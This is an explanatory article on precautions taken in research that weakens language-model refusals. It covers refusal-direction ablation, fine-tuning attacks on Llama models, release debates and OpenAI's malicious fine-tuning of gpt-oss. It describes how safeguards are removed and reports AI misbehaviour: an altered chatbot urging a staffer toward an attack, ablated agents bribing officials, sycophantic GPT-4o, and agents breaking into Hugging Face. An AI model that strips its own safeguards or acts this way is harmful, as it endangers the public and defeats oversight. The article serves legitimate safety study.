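# Safety precautions in research on language models with weakened refusals

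## What refusal ablation is and which risks the precautions address

Refusal ablation alters a language model so that it refuses far fewer of the requests its developer trained it to refuse. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude normally refuse to give bomb-making instructions, for example. AI safety researchers sometimes weaken refusal because they cannot learn certain things about a model while it keeps refusing. Other people could misuse the altered model, so researchers take precautions. They restrict who can run it and on which machines, alter it no more than the research question requires, do not share the altered weights, and publish totals instead of the harmful text.

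### Refusal, and what ablation changes

A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, and it gains most of its knowledge at this stage, including knowledge of chemistry and computer security that people can misuse. The developer then has people judge sample answers and adjusts the model's weights towards the answers they prefer. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes two common techniques for doing this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the judgements to train a separate scoring model, whose scores then guide the language model's training. Direct preference optimization skips the scoring model and adjusts the weights directly from the judgements. The model learns to refuse where people prefer a refusal, but it still answers some harmful requests and refuses some harmless ones.

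None of this deletes the underlying knowledge, so a model that declines to explain a poison may well still contain the explanation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points to evidence that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

A running language model represents text as long lists of numbers. Refusal depends heavily on one recognisable pattern in these numbers, the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. Refusal ablation, also known as abliteration, suppresses that pattern. The model then refuses much less and usually performs almost as well on ordinary tasks, though there can be off-target effects (changes in behaviour other than refusal).

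Refusal ablation reduces refusals but does not eliminate them, although press accounts tend to describe the result as a model that never refuses. Sokhansanj gave 50 harmful requests to 20 altered models, some of them altered by methods other than ablation, and to five unaltered models. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Some of the altered models' non-compliant responses were not refusals, because Sokhansanj also counted nonsense and software errors as non-compliance.

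Researchers can suppress the pattern temporarily or permanently. In a temporary intervention, a program suppresses the pattern while the model generates its answer. The weights on disk don't change, so the model refuses as usual once the program stops. A permanent edit changes the weights and produces a new file, so the altered model still exists after the experiment. Anyone who obtains that file can copy it and run it like any other model.

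After a temporary intervention, the researcher still has the code and the direction vector. If the original model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its weights, somebody else can use these to repeat the intervention or make it permanent. Avoiding permanent edits therefore does little to reduce this risk if the study publishes its direction vectors.

Fine-tuning also weakens refusals, by training the model further on examples of compliance. It leaves an altered file behind, and the examples may also teach the model something new, so tests on a fine-tuned model don't measure quite the same thing as tests on an ablated one. Helpful-only models are versions that developers themselves train to comply with all requests and use for testing. They have no refusal to ablate, but losing control of the file would be as bad as losing control of a permanently edited one. Jailbreaks are prompts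 worded to trick a model into complying. They leave the weights unchanged, and Sokhansanj notes that providers can patch against them, which nobody can do for an edited file on someone else's computer.

### Why researchers weaken refusal

One reason to remove refusals is to measure what a model can do. If a model declines most of the questions in a test of whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon, its low score reflects its refusal training and very little of what it knows. That knowledge matters because somebody may later strip the refusals out. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Such safeguards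 protect people only while they stay in place, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot ensure that they do. Casper and colleagues therefore consider tests on deliberately tampered models necessary for judging the real risk.

Researchers also weaken refusal to test defences. Some developers try to build models that stay safe under tampering, for example by keeping hazardous material out of the training data, and researchers have to tamper with these models to find out whether this works. The results so far are mixed. Casper and colleagues read the evidence as suggesting that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering gives fairly durable protection, while filtering aimed at a tendency, such as refusal, does not. They also hold that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make them harder to remove. Measuring how much harder requires an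 attacker or a researcher acting as one.

Refusal can also mask behaviour unrelated to weapons. For example, training may have taught a model to dismiss questions about its own internal states, so a researcher who asks whether it can detect anything about them will get a trained denial. Weakening refusal is one way to get past this denial, but too strong an intervention might create the behaviour it was supposed to uncover. Some researchers therefore look for a minimum effective dose, the smallest weakening that still produces the effect under study.

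### How such research can do harm

The altered model may do harm while the experiment is still running. A chatbot can only produce text, but that text can be harmful. In September 2026 the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, let members of Congress and their staff try out altered models. One staffer obtained a plan for a terrorist attack and then asked whether to go through with it. NCITE (2026) reports that the chatbot answered, "Yes, you should". An agent, meaning a model that can run commands and use a network, poses a more serious risk because it can attack real machines before anyone has read the logs. A temporarily altered agent can do the same damage as a permanently altered one for as long as the intervention lasts.

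The weights may also get out, through theft, carelessness or a decision to publish. Unlike most mistakes in research, this cannot be undone. In an example from Casper and colleagues, OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers, after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A developer cannot do the same for files that people have already downloaded. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of altered models on Hugging Face, the main public host for open-weight models, found that other users had repackaged each original altered model an average of 2.4 times, mostly into compressed formats that run on home computers. Hugging Face has since taken down one account with 936 such copies, but according to 10a Labs, copies of those models persist elsewhere.

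Other people may copy the method without anyone leaking it, since they need only a paper or a piece of code and an open-weight model to use it on. The 10a Labs survey of altered models gives some idea of how much convenience matters. In the 22 months before a tool that automates the work appeared in late 2025, people published about 89 original altered models a month. In the four and a half months after it, they published about 338 a month, and the number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The tool cannot explain the whole rise, since it accounts for only 54% of the originals from early 2026 and the rest also came faster than before. But 10a Labs found that it already accounted for more than half of new originals in its first month, which is probably not a coincidence.

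The last danger lies in the model's answers, because a study that prints an altered model's replies to questions about crime publishes advice on crime, whether or not the advice is sound. Sokhansanj put all the raw responses from the 20 altered models online, with a warning that they contain depictions of violence and encouragement of self-harm. NCITE's account of the September event describes a step-by-step attack plan but reproduces none of it.

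### What each precaution can prevent

The precautions do not substitute for one another, because most of them bear on only one or two of these dangers.

| Precaution | Harm during the experiment | Escape of altered weights | Copying of the method | Harmful outputs in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted compute (limits on access, network connections and copying) | Less likely, if the isolation holds | Theft and careless copying less likely | No effect | No effect |
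| Temporary intervention | No effect while it runs | No altered file to lose | No effect | No effect |
| Minimum effective dose | Possibly less likely | A lost file still refuses more | No effect | Fewer harmful outputs to begin with |
| Withholding altered weights | No effect | Rules out publication, not theft | No effect | No effect |
| Withholding code, prompts and direction vectors | No effect | Harder to recreate the model | Slower, if the method is new | No effect |
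| Gated release (users log in, apply or accept terms) | No effect | Slower, until a recipient republishes | Slower, if the gate covers the code | Slower, if the gate covers the outputs |
| Aggregate-only publication (rates and scores alone) | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevented |

The fewest precautions address the risk that others will copy the method. A laboratory can run its altered model on an isolated machine, delete it afterwards and report its results only as percentages, but readers can still use the methods section of its paper to make another one. Withholding the code hinders people who could not write it themselves, but much less so once someone else has published a working version.

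Gating access to a model offers limited protection because it restricts only the people who get the model from the gated source. Sokhansanj observes that third parties who rehost a model on Hugging Face do not necessarily require the login that the original host required. A single recipient who reposts the file without a gate makes it available to everyone.

Publishing only aggregate results prevents the harm it is meant to prevent, but it makes the results harder to check. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether each response complies, and these automatic graders vary widely in reliability. Sokhansanj compared five of them with hand labels on 300 responses. On the simple question of whether the altered model had complied, the weakest grader agreed with the hand labels 68.3% of the time and the strongest 99.7%. A reader who sees only the final rate cannot tell how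 reliable the grader was. Sokhansanj published everything, so others can check the grading. This probably gave criminals little they could not have produced themselves, since anyone could already download the models that wrote the responses.

### Marginal risk and the altered models already public

That last argument appeals to marginal risk, which is the harm an artifact adds to what is already possible with public models and methods. (An artifact here is anything from a study that others could reuse, such as weights, code, prompts or outputs.) Assessing marginal risk means comparing the danger if the researcher publishes the artifact with the danger if they withhold it, and neither is zero. If a stranger could find an equivalent in ten minutes, withholding the artifact protects almost nobody, so the number of altered models already public matters a good deal.

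The figure that reached the widest audience comes from *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story from May that the local station WYSU carried. It reports that Hugging Face lists over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. The story cites no study for that count, but it credits NCITE with a separate finding that abliterated models on the platform outnumber those altered by other methods. That finding may come from a brief on "abliterated" models that NCITE (2026) mentioned in an April notice about an earlier workshop for Congress. NCITE itself gave a lower count later, in September, of more than 5,000 abliterated models, up from none in 2023.

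Other counts differ more, largely because they count other things. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 in July 2026, going by several tags for removed safeguards. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories (a repository is a folder on the site that usually holds one model) by September 2025. But the search terms included "roleplay", which may have swept in models that nobody altered to stop refusing. The fullest recent count is the one by 10a Labs, which covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and comes to 12,360 repositories:

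- 3,471 original altered models
- 8,164 repackaged copies
- 547 merges of altered models with others
- 178 datasets for removing safeguards

The 3,471 originals are more informative about marginal risk than a count that includes repackaged copies, because repackaging makes an existing model easier to run but does not add a new one.

All of these figures are estimates based on labels, because nobody can test every model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of altered models in cybercrime, puts the number of models on Hugging Face at 700,000 in June 2024 and the time to install one at ten minutes or more. 10a Labs used a language model to sort its search results, discarded 30.3% of them as false hits, and did not check the sorting against human judgement. Its count also leaves out private repositories and other hosting sites. The true total could be considerably higher or lower, but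 no plausible correction would reduce it to a handful.

Publishing the weights of one more altered version of a small, popular open-weight model therefore seems to add little risk. That conclusion does not extend to every altered model. 10a Labs found that 41% of the repositories it counted hold models of three to eight billion parameters (weights), a size that runs on a good home computer. An altered version of a much more capable model would offer capabilities that thousands of small ones do not. Sokhansanj found that altered models of 14 billion parameters sometimes complied as readily as models of 70 billion, but compliance only means that the model answers, and a weak model may comply with everything and get the chemistry wrong. The counts are also of little use for judging the risk of publishing a new method. A new technique that defeats a new defence has no public equivalent on the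 day of publication, however many models people have altered with older techniques.

Another objection is to judging by marginal risk itself, which is a fair test of a single decision but a poor guide to a policy that thousands of people follow. Nearly everyone who uploaded one of those 3,471 models could have said that the upload changed nothing because so many were already there, and most would have been right, but the number of available models still grew.

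The harm done by the existing stock is harder to establish than its size. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects built on altered models and classed 411 of them, a quarter, as malicious by design, for hacking, fraud or malware. This is evidence of what the makers intended, but not of whether the software worked or whom it hurt. WYSU reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, but this is an anecdote. Few of the public models seem to come from research groups, and Sokhansanj judged most providers to be individuals and small teams. If so, research has contributed to the stock mainly through its methods, and the precautions do least to address that danger.

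The *International AI Safety Report* treats removable safeguards as a problem with no clean solution. In passages quoted by NPR, it warns that people can misuse features that are useful in medicine or research, and that legitimate use is difficult to tell from malicious use once weights are public. Hosting platforms can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes, but a model that merely refuses less does not clearly fit that description. The report also puts open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and Casper and colleagues cite estimates of six to twelve months, so a laboratory that withholds an altered version of a leading model probably delays a comparable open model by months. Even that delay has some value in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the stronger closed models to find and patch flaws before attackers have an equally capable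 open one.

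## Two early release decisions: Llama 2-Chat in 2023 and the refusal direction in 2024

Two teams that weakened refusal in open-weight models made opposite decisions about what to publish. In October 2023, one team withheld nearly everything needed to repeat its work. In April 2024, the other released its method and code. Both teams had members from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme for AI safety researchers, and both wanted to warn people that safety training on open-weight models is fragile. Some of their reasons for these decisions can now be checked against later events.

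### Lermen and colleagues withhold the method

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned the largest chat model in Meta's Llama 2 family, the strongest open-weight family at its release. They used LoRA, a cheap and common form of fine-tuning. With one graphics processor and less than $200, they reduced the model's refusals to about 1% of harmful requests. It refused 5 of 520 requests from an existing collection and 5 of 783 from their own, while the original model had refused 744 of those 783. A person read all the altered model's answers to the team's own collection, so that count did not rely on software alone. Scores on two tests of general ability barely changed.

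They did not release the model's weights, because somebody might misuse them, and they protected them with "standard security best practices", which they do not describe. They also withheld their training examples and exact method so that the work would be harder to repeat. In a forum post about the study, they said they could leave these out because the basic concept, the cost and the results were enough to make the point convincingly. They accepted that the announcement alone might inspire imitators. But they offered to share their 783 test requests with people who asked.

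Who could get access to the model is harder to establish. In 2023 the team wrote that it would not release the weights "publicly or privately to anyone outside" the research group. The revised paper of May 2024 mentions only public release and does not explain the change. Under the forum post, a commenter suggested a way to study the altered model's internals. A reply that seems to come from the team offered the commenter access, provided they had some background in such work. The rule may therefore have been looser in practice than the original statement.

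At least one other researcher did receive the training examples. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, used them to fine-tune Meta's next model, Llama 3, and still described them as proprietary. Volkov worked at Palisade Research, the organisation Rogers-Smith and Ladish belonged to, so this looks like sharing among colleagues.

Lermen and colleagues were less strict about outputs. Under a content warning, they printed a selection of the model's harmful answers, including advice on manipulating a partner into staying. They had some reason to print them, because a refusal rate doesn't measure whether the answers make sense. Volkov found a better compromise by cutting off each sample answer after its opening words, which shows that the model complied but gives the reader nothing to use.

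Lermen and colleagues also made a marginal-risk argument. They judged the risk of direct misuse to be low because other people had already released versions of Llama 2 that would help with anything, and these refused only slightly more often than the team's own model. If that is right, withholding the weights gave little protection. But most of those public models were built from the base model, meaning Llama 2 before Meta had trained it to be a helpful assistant. Gade, first author of a sister study on a smaller Llama 2-Chat model, found an altered chat model more helpful than one built from the base model. He based this on a handful of conversations and had not yet collected the human ratings he planned.

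### What commenters objected to

One commenter on the forum post had found the same weakness but kept quiet about it, because they had no solution and thought it wrong to publicise a safety problem without one. They voted the post down for discussing the mechanics at length, although the team had withheld its data and exact method. Another commenter planned to take similar results privately to politicians. The team replied that it had asked quite a few people whether publication would add danger. It also argued that someone had to show clearly that current safety training does not survive fine-tuning, but the first commenter was not persuaded.

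Gade gave a more specific defence in the discussion of the sister study. He had expected the fine-tuning to work to some degree but had not known what it would cost. A developer deciding whether to release weights needs to know the cost, since a safeguard that costs millions to remove is very different from one that costs $200. This seems a good reason to publish the cost, though it doesn't justify publishing the training examples, which the team withheld.

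Another commenter asked how much an altered model would help a criminal who could lie to an ordinary chatbot about the purpose of a request. Lermen's side answered that companies could eventually make chat services very hard to trick, whereas anyone who holds the weights can always fine-tune them again. That prediction did not settle how much the altered Llama 2 would have helped such a criminal in 2023. Someone else worried that if companies stopped releasing weights, safety research would move into a few private laboratories and might get worse.

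### Arditi and colleagues publish the method

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) investigated how refusal works inside 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they suppressed the refusal direction, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. When they added it during harmless requests, the models began to refuse those too, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. This second result suggests that the direction helps cause refusal, because adding a pattern that merely accompanied refusal would probably not have made the models refuse.

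Most scores on general tests stayed close to those of the original models. Accuracy fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and the drop was between 1.0 and 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues note that some TruthfulQA questions come close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, so the drop may be partly related to refusal. They also warn that larger or later models may work differently.

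The team published its code, a demonstration notebook and a full account of the method. It does not seem to have posted any altered weights, since Volkov had to obtain them "in private correspondence". Withholding the weights provided little protection once the code was public.

The justification for disclosure changed slightly between the forum post and the paper. In the April post that announced the finding, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the team wrote that disclosure introduced no new risk, because fine-tuning could already undo safety training cheaply and the base versions of all the models, which had no safety training, were public. They also hoped that the work would motivate more robust safety training. In the June paper, Arditi and colleagues conceded that the method "marginally lowers the bar", because it could alter a 70-billion-parameter model for less than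 $5 and needed no examples of harmful answers. They still thought that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, and they hoped that the paper would inform decisions about future releases.

| | Lermen and colleagues | Arditi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | Not public | Apparently not public; shared privately at least once |
| Method and code | General approach only | Full account, code and demonstration |
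| Data | Training examples kept back; test requests available to people who ask | Requests from existing public collections |
| Argument about misuse | Details would help others repeat the work | Others can already remove refusals cheaply |
| Argument about benefit | The concept, cost and results are enough to warn developers | Open evidence informs release decisions and encourages better defences |

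Arditi and colleagues cite Lermen's study as evidence that fine-tuning removes safeguards. Lermen's team had withheld its method to avoid making removal easier, but its published result then helped to justify releasing an easier method. Marginal-risk arguments have the awkward effect that a warning about weak safeguards makes publishing the next way around them seem less risky, even if hardly anyone has yet used the first.

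The discussion under the April post focused more on credit and usefulness than on misuse. One commenter doubted that people who wanted to remove refusals would choose this technique over careful fine-tuning. Andy Zou, whose team had published earlier work on steering models through their internal activity, objected that his team had already released a demonstration of bypassing refusal. Arditi's team replied that the demonstration covered one prompt on one model, and added a section on related work.

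### Did withholding slow misuse?

Withholding could not keep the idea secret, because two other teams, both cited by Lermen and colleagues, also reported in 2023 that a small amount of fine-tuning undoes safety training. One of them used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. These results also made up for some of the lost transparency, since readers could believe the claim without seeing Lermen's data.

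Removing safety training also became faster and cheaper. Volkov estimates that the computing time needed fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. He altered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 by standard fine-tuning for less than $2.50. Comparing this with Lermen's $200 overstates the drop, because Lermen's figure included the cost of producing training examples, while Volkov already had his own.

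Those examples were probably the most useful thing Lermen's team withheld. An outsider who wanted to fine-tune a model had to write, buy or generate a set, which takes some effort and judgement even if it costs little money. Arditi's method removed this step, so people could get around whatever delay Lermen's team had gained by withholding its data.

Volkov notes that a good altered version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was public within 20 days of the model's release, and offers this as an example of how quickly people remove safeguards from open models. But that version was abliterated, which means it relied on the finding Arditi's team had published that spring. The example shows how fast people move once a convenient method is available, and is weaker evidence of how long they would have taken without one.

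The 2023 study's warning to developers had no visible effect on its main target, Meta, which released Llama 3 with open weights the following year. The revised paper makes the more modest recommendation that developers measure the risk from fine-tuning before deciding to release weights. A developer can do that without Lermen's model or data, so withholding them did not make this recommendation harder to follow.

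The Llama 2-Chat study may have received less attention because it was less open. MATS lists 173 citations for the paper by Lermen and colleagues, while the supervisor of the refusal-direction paper counted more than 400 for that one. Openness is only one possible reason for the difference. Arditi and colleagues also had a surprising scientific result, which they presented in the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

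### Did publishing add little?

The most useful evidence here is a retrospective that the paper's supervisor, evidently Neel Nanda, wrote under the April 2024 post. Before publication he had thought the release was clearly fine, because anyone who wanted an altered model would fine-tune one, and one such person could share it with everyone else. He later wrote, "I was wrong on that one—there was real demand!" He attributed the demand to the method being easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and to the libraries and tutorials others built around it. By then he counted about 5,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, three of which had more than 100,000 downloads each.

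He originally treated removing refusals as either possible or impossible, and on that view a second method adds nothing. But many people who would never have used the harder method will use one that takes an afternoon and no training data. Arditi and colleagues were probably right that they had made removal only a little easier for experts, but they seem to have underestimated how many people needed only a slightly easier method.

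Nanda still believes that altered open models would have been available anyway and that the paper made no big difference. He has a point, because one altered copy of a model can serve any number of users, so the thousandth copy adds much less than the first. Ordinary fine-tuning also cost only a few dollars within three months of the forum post. The sharpest rise in new altered models that 10a Labs recorded came with the automated tool of late 2025, about a year and a half after the paper. If the paper alone had been enough, that rise should have come sooner. But the tool automates abliteration, so the finding was still necessary, even though someone else had to make it convenient to use.

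The finding that suppressing one direction removes most refusal gives a skilled reader most of the method. The team could still have withheld the code and the demonstration, as Lermen's team had done with its data. This would have slowed the people who went on to write libraries and tutorials, but probably not by much, since they were skilled and only a few of them were needed.

### Did publishing help defenders?

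By 11 May 2024, about two weeks after the forum post, other researchers had published a post applying the finding to a Llama 3 agent. Lermen, who had withheld his own method the year before, pursued the same question with co-authors in a workshop paper, *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70b Agents* (Lermen et al., 2024). They found that ablated agents could complete harmful tasks such as bribing officials, and that the unaltered Llama 3.1 models were willing to do most of the harmful tasks anyway. Developers can act on the second result, because it means that refusals learned in conversation do not carry over well to agents. But the team could have made the altered agents by fine-tuning, and it did not need them to discover that the ordinary ones complied.

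Nanda's retrospective gives more direct evidence that publication helped defence. He mentions a paper from Meta on guarding against the technique and says that the finding inspired at least some research inside all the leading AI companies. Both support the claim that publication helps defenders study the problem, but neither shows that it has protected anyone. People were still uploading hundreds of new altered models a month in early 2026, so any defences that work have evidently not reached many of the open-weight models that people choose to alter. Nanda thinks the refusal direction paper probably made people more aware of how fragile open safeguards are, but he does not know whether this changed anything.

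### What would have happened anyway

Altered versions of the main open-weight models would almost certainly exist without either paper, because some were public before Lermen's team finished its work and the cost of fine-tuning was already falling. Someone else would probably have found the refusal direction before long, too. Zou's team was doing closely related work, and Nanda recalls regarding it as standard wisdom that models represent most concepts as single directions. The refusal direction paper is more plausibly responsible for how popular this one technique became and how early it spread.

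Nobody knows how many of the thousands of abliterated models replaced fine-tuned ones that the same people would otherwise have made. A count of altered models from before and after April 2024 would help, but the count by 10a Labs begins in January 2024, which leaves less than four months of earlier data for comparison. Even a good count would not show how much harm followed, because downloads do not show what people did with the models or whether they would have used a fine-tuned one instead.

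## OpenAI's gpt-oss tests: altered weights kept inside the laboratory

In 2025 OpenAI weakened the refusals of its own model gpt-oss-120b before release and used the results to help decide whether to publish it. The model is the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI published on 5 August 2025. OpenAI did not release the altered versions. Lermen's and Arditi's teams altered models that other companies had already released, so their findings came too late to affect those releases.

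*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which a team at OpenAI carried out. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but the team argues that this shows little about the model after somebody has removed its refusals. The team therefore altered gpt-oss and measured what it could then do. They call this malicious fine-tuning because it imitates a malicious user.

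### The assumed adversary

One altered version, a helpful-only model, refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and did about as well as the original model on a test of graduate-level science. To find out what an adversary could achieve by teaching the model new skills, OpenAI also trained one version on compliance, biology problems and web research, and another on puzzles from hacking competitions.

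The tests assume an adversary that has experienced machine-learning engineers, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI simulated this adversary using its own best training methods. Few of the individuals who upload altered models to Hugging Face could do similar training, so the tests probably overstate the danger from their uploads.

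OpenAI's definition left out some adversaries who could do more. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the result for others to build on. The tests also left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because Wallace and colleagues thought the model was far below a worrying level.

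### How the altered models scored

Under OpenAI's internal rules, a model reaches the "High" level of capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The team mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the High level. For biology, the team used a helpful-only version of o3 so that refusals would not lower its scores. For cybersecurity, it used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time. In biology, it also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

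| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Little-known practical knowledge in biology | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
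| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on a simulated network | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

The results on long questions about biological threats show why the team had to remove refusals. The released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, which hid nearly all of its knowledge of the subject. The altered model beat the expert baseline of roughly 20%. On the laboratory protocols, it did worse than human experts, even after extra training aimed at that weakness.

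The unaltered model never refused during the cybersecurity tests, so refusals did not lower its score. Training on hacking puzzles raised the score slightly, by less than the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the model's failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and trouble with its tools, which the training did little to fix.

The comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to other open-weight models, because the team lacked the capacity to fine-tune all of them in the same way and so underestimated what an adversary could get from them. The team may also have underestimated what an adversary could get from gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that an adversary might gain more by restoring the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training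 data.

When OpenAI first trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. It did not do this for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After OpenAI removed refusals from both models, they did about equally well in biology. This may mean that adding the text back would not help an adversary much. It also suggests that the reduction gave little protection. That fits poorly with the view of Casper and colleagues that filtering out whole fields works fairly well, though halving some collections is a much milder measure.

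### The release decision

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered versions did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also examined whether the release would make open-weight models as a whole more dangerous in biology, and found that some existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most tests. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability, and say that their results contributed to the decision to go ahead.

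The altered gpt-oss scored slightly below o3, which offers little reassurance because o3 itself seems to have been close to the High level. METR calls o3 close to the threshold and notes that it had beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly where that line is. METR asked for clear criteria and the reasons behind them. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, which it did not share. The results show that altered gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not what score would have stopped the release.

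At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with another open model, DeepSeek R1-0528. Two other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 while the tests were under way, and OpenAI says these models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss no longer stood out. Their arrival therefore strengthened the marginal-risk argument for releasing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues warn that successive releases could each add little risk but together raise it to a high level, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

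### What withholding the altered weights protects

Wallace and colleagues published an outline of the training, but not the altered weights or a detailed recipe. They thought the benefits of being open about the tests outweighed the little help an outline would give adversaries. Anyone can download the unaltered gpt-oss and try to repeat the work, and OpenAI ran the tests to find out what would happen if somebody did. Its case for release rests on the altered model not being dangerous enough to justify withholding gpt-oss, and would be much the same if the altered weights had leaked.

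Withholding the altered weights forces anyone else who wants them to repeat the work. The resources this takes vary a great deal between the versions. Removing refusals alone takes few, as Volkov's work on Llama 3 had shown, and Wallace and colleagues point to public "uncensored" versions of other open models. Keeping the plain helpful-only version private therefore does little to protect the public.

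The biology version would be much harder to reproduce. OpenAI used its own training system and some private data, including a set it had made with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of this material takes more expertise than a novice is likely to have. But a novice could run a finished model someone else had trained. OpenAI's threshold for biology is about help to novices, so this is the best reason for keeping the biology version private.

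This reason for withholding the altered weights is weaker than the adversary's assumed budget suggests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the web-browsing tool. An adversary can remove refusals cheaply, and the released gpt-oss can already use a browser, although OpenAI trained the altered version to use it better. The expensive biology data seems to have contributed less. Extra training improved the cybersecurity version so little that an adversary would gain almost nothing from having it.

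The altered models could still be stolen, and Wallace and colleagues do not describe how OpenAI stored them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company encrypted the saved versions of Astra, a more capable model, and tightened control over who can use them. These measures apply to Astra's weights in general, and a helpful-only version of such a model would need them most.

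Withholding the altered weights hardly limited OpenAI, which could still report the scores, but it made it harder for others to check whether the company had tried hard enough. A low score might mean that gpt-oss cannot do much harm, or only that the team trained it badly. Outsiders can fine-tune the public model themselves. If they get a much higher score than OpenAI did, they have shown that the company underestimated the risk, but a lower score tells them little because they may have had worse data or less skill.

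### What outside reviewers received

OpenAI gave outside reviewers different kinds of access. METR reviewed the method by reading an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and records of tests on an altered o4-mini. It then met the researchers to ask questions. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

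The review still led to improvements. For example, METR asked for further checks on the test of published laboratory protocols. An earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all its reviewers and says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent. METR considers five of its six urgent requests met, all except the one for clear risk criteria.

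METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says it changed no conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. Those differences might have helped readers judge how OpenAI responded to the request for risk criteria.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the altered model itself. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI and SecureBio ran four automated tests together. According to OpenAI's model card, SecureBio also tested the model manually and set it some longer design tasks. Wallace and colleagues do not specify whether SecureBio received the weights or used the model remotely. Remote use seems more likely, because OpenAI describes the altered versions as internal and has since let evaluators work remotely.

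OpenAI's two accounts of the outcome differ slightly. Wallace and colleagues report that the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on the four automated tests, and some three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. The model card places it below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". Both could be true, since the model card covers more kinds of test. But the SecureBio scores, the closest thing to an independent check, do not clearly show on the automated tests that the altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3.

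### Helpful-only models for outside testers in 2026

Two tests of closed models in 2026 show how much the results can depend on the version an evaluator receives. SecureBio had access to pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April. OpenAI had turned off the separate filters that block dangerous biology questions, but the model still had its trained refusals. It partly or completely refused 23% of attempts at a task about getting genetic sequences past the screening that DNA suppliers use. It also refused so many steps of a protein-design exercise that SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions from the rest.

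Evaluators cannot solve this problem just by leaving refusals out of the average. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then supplied much of the answer anyway, as a "safer" alternative. In one part of the protein-design exercise, it began every response with a refusal and still earned points. Counting such responses as failures understates what the model can do, and excluding them discards some of the evidence of its abilities.

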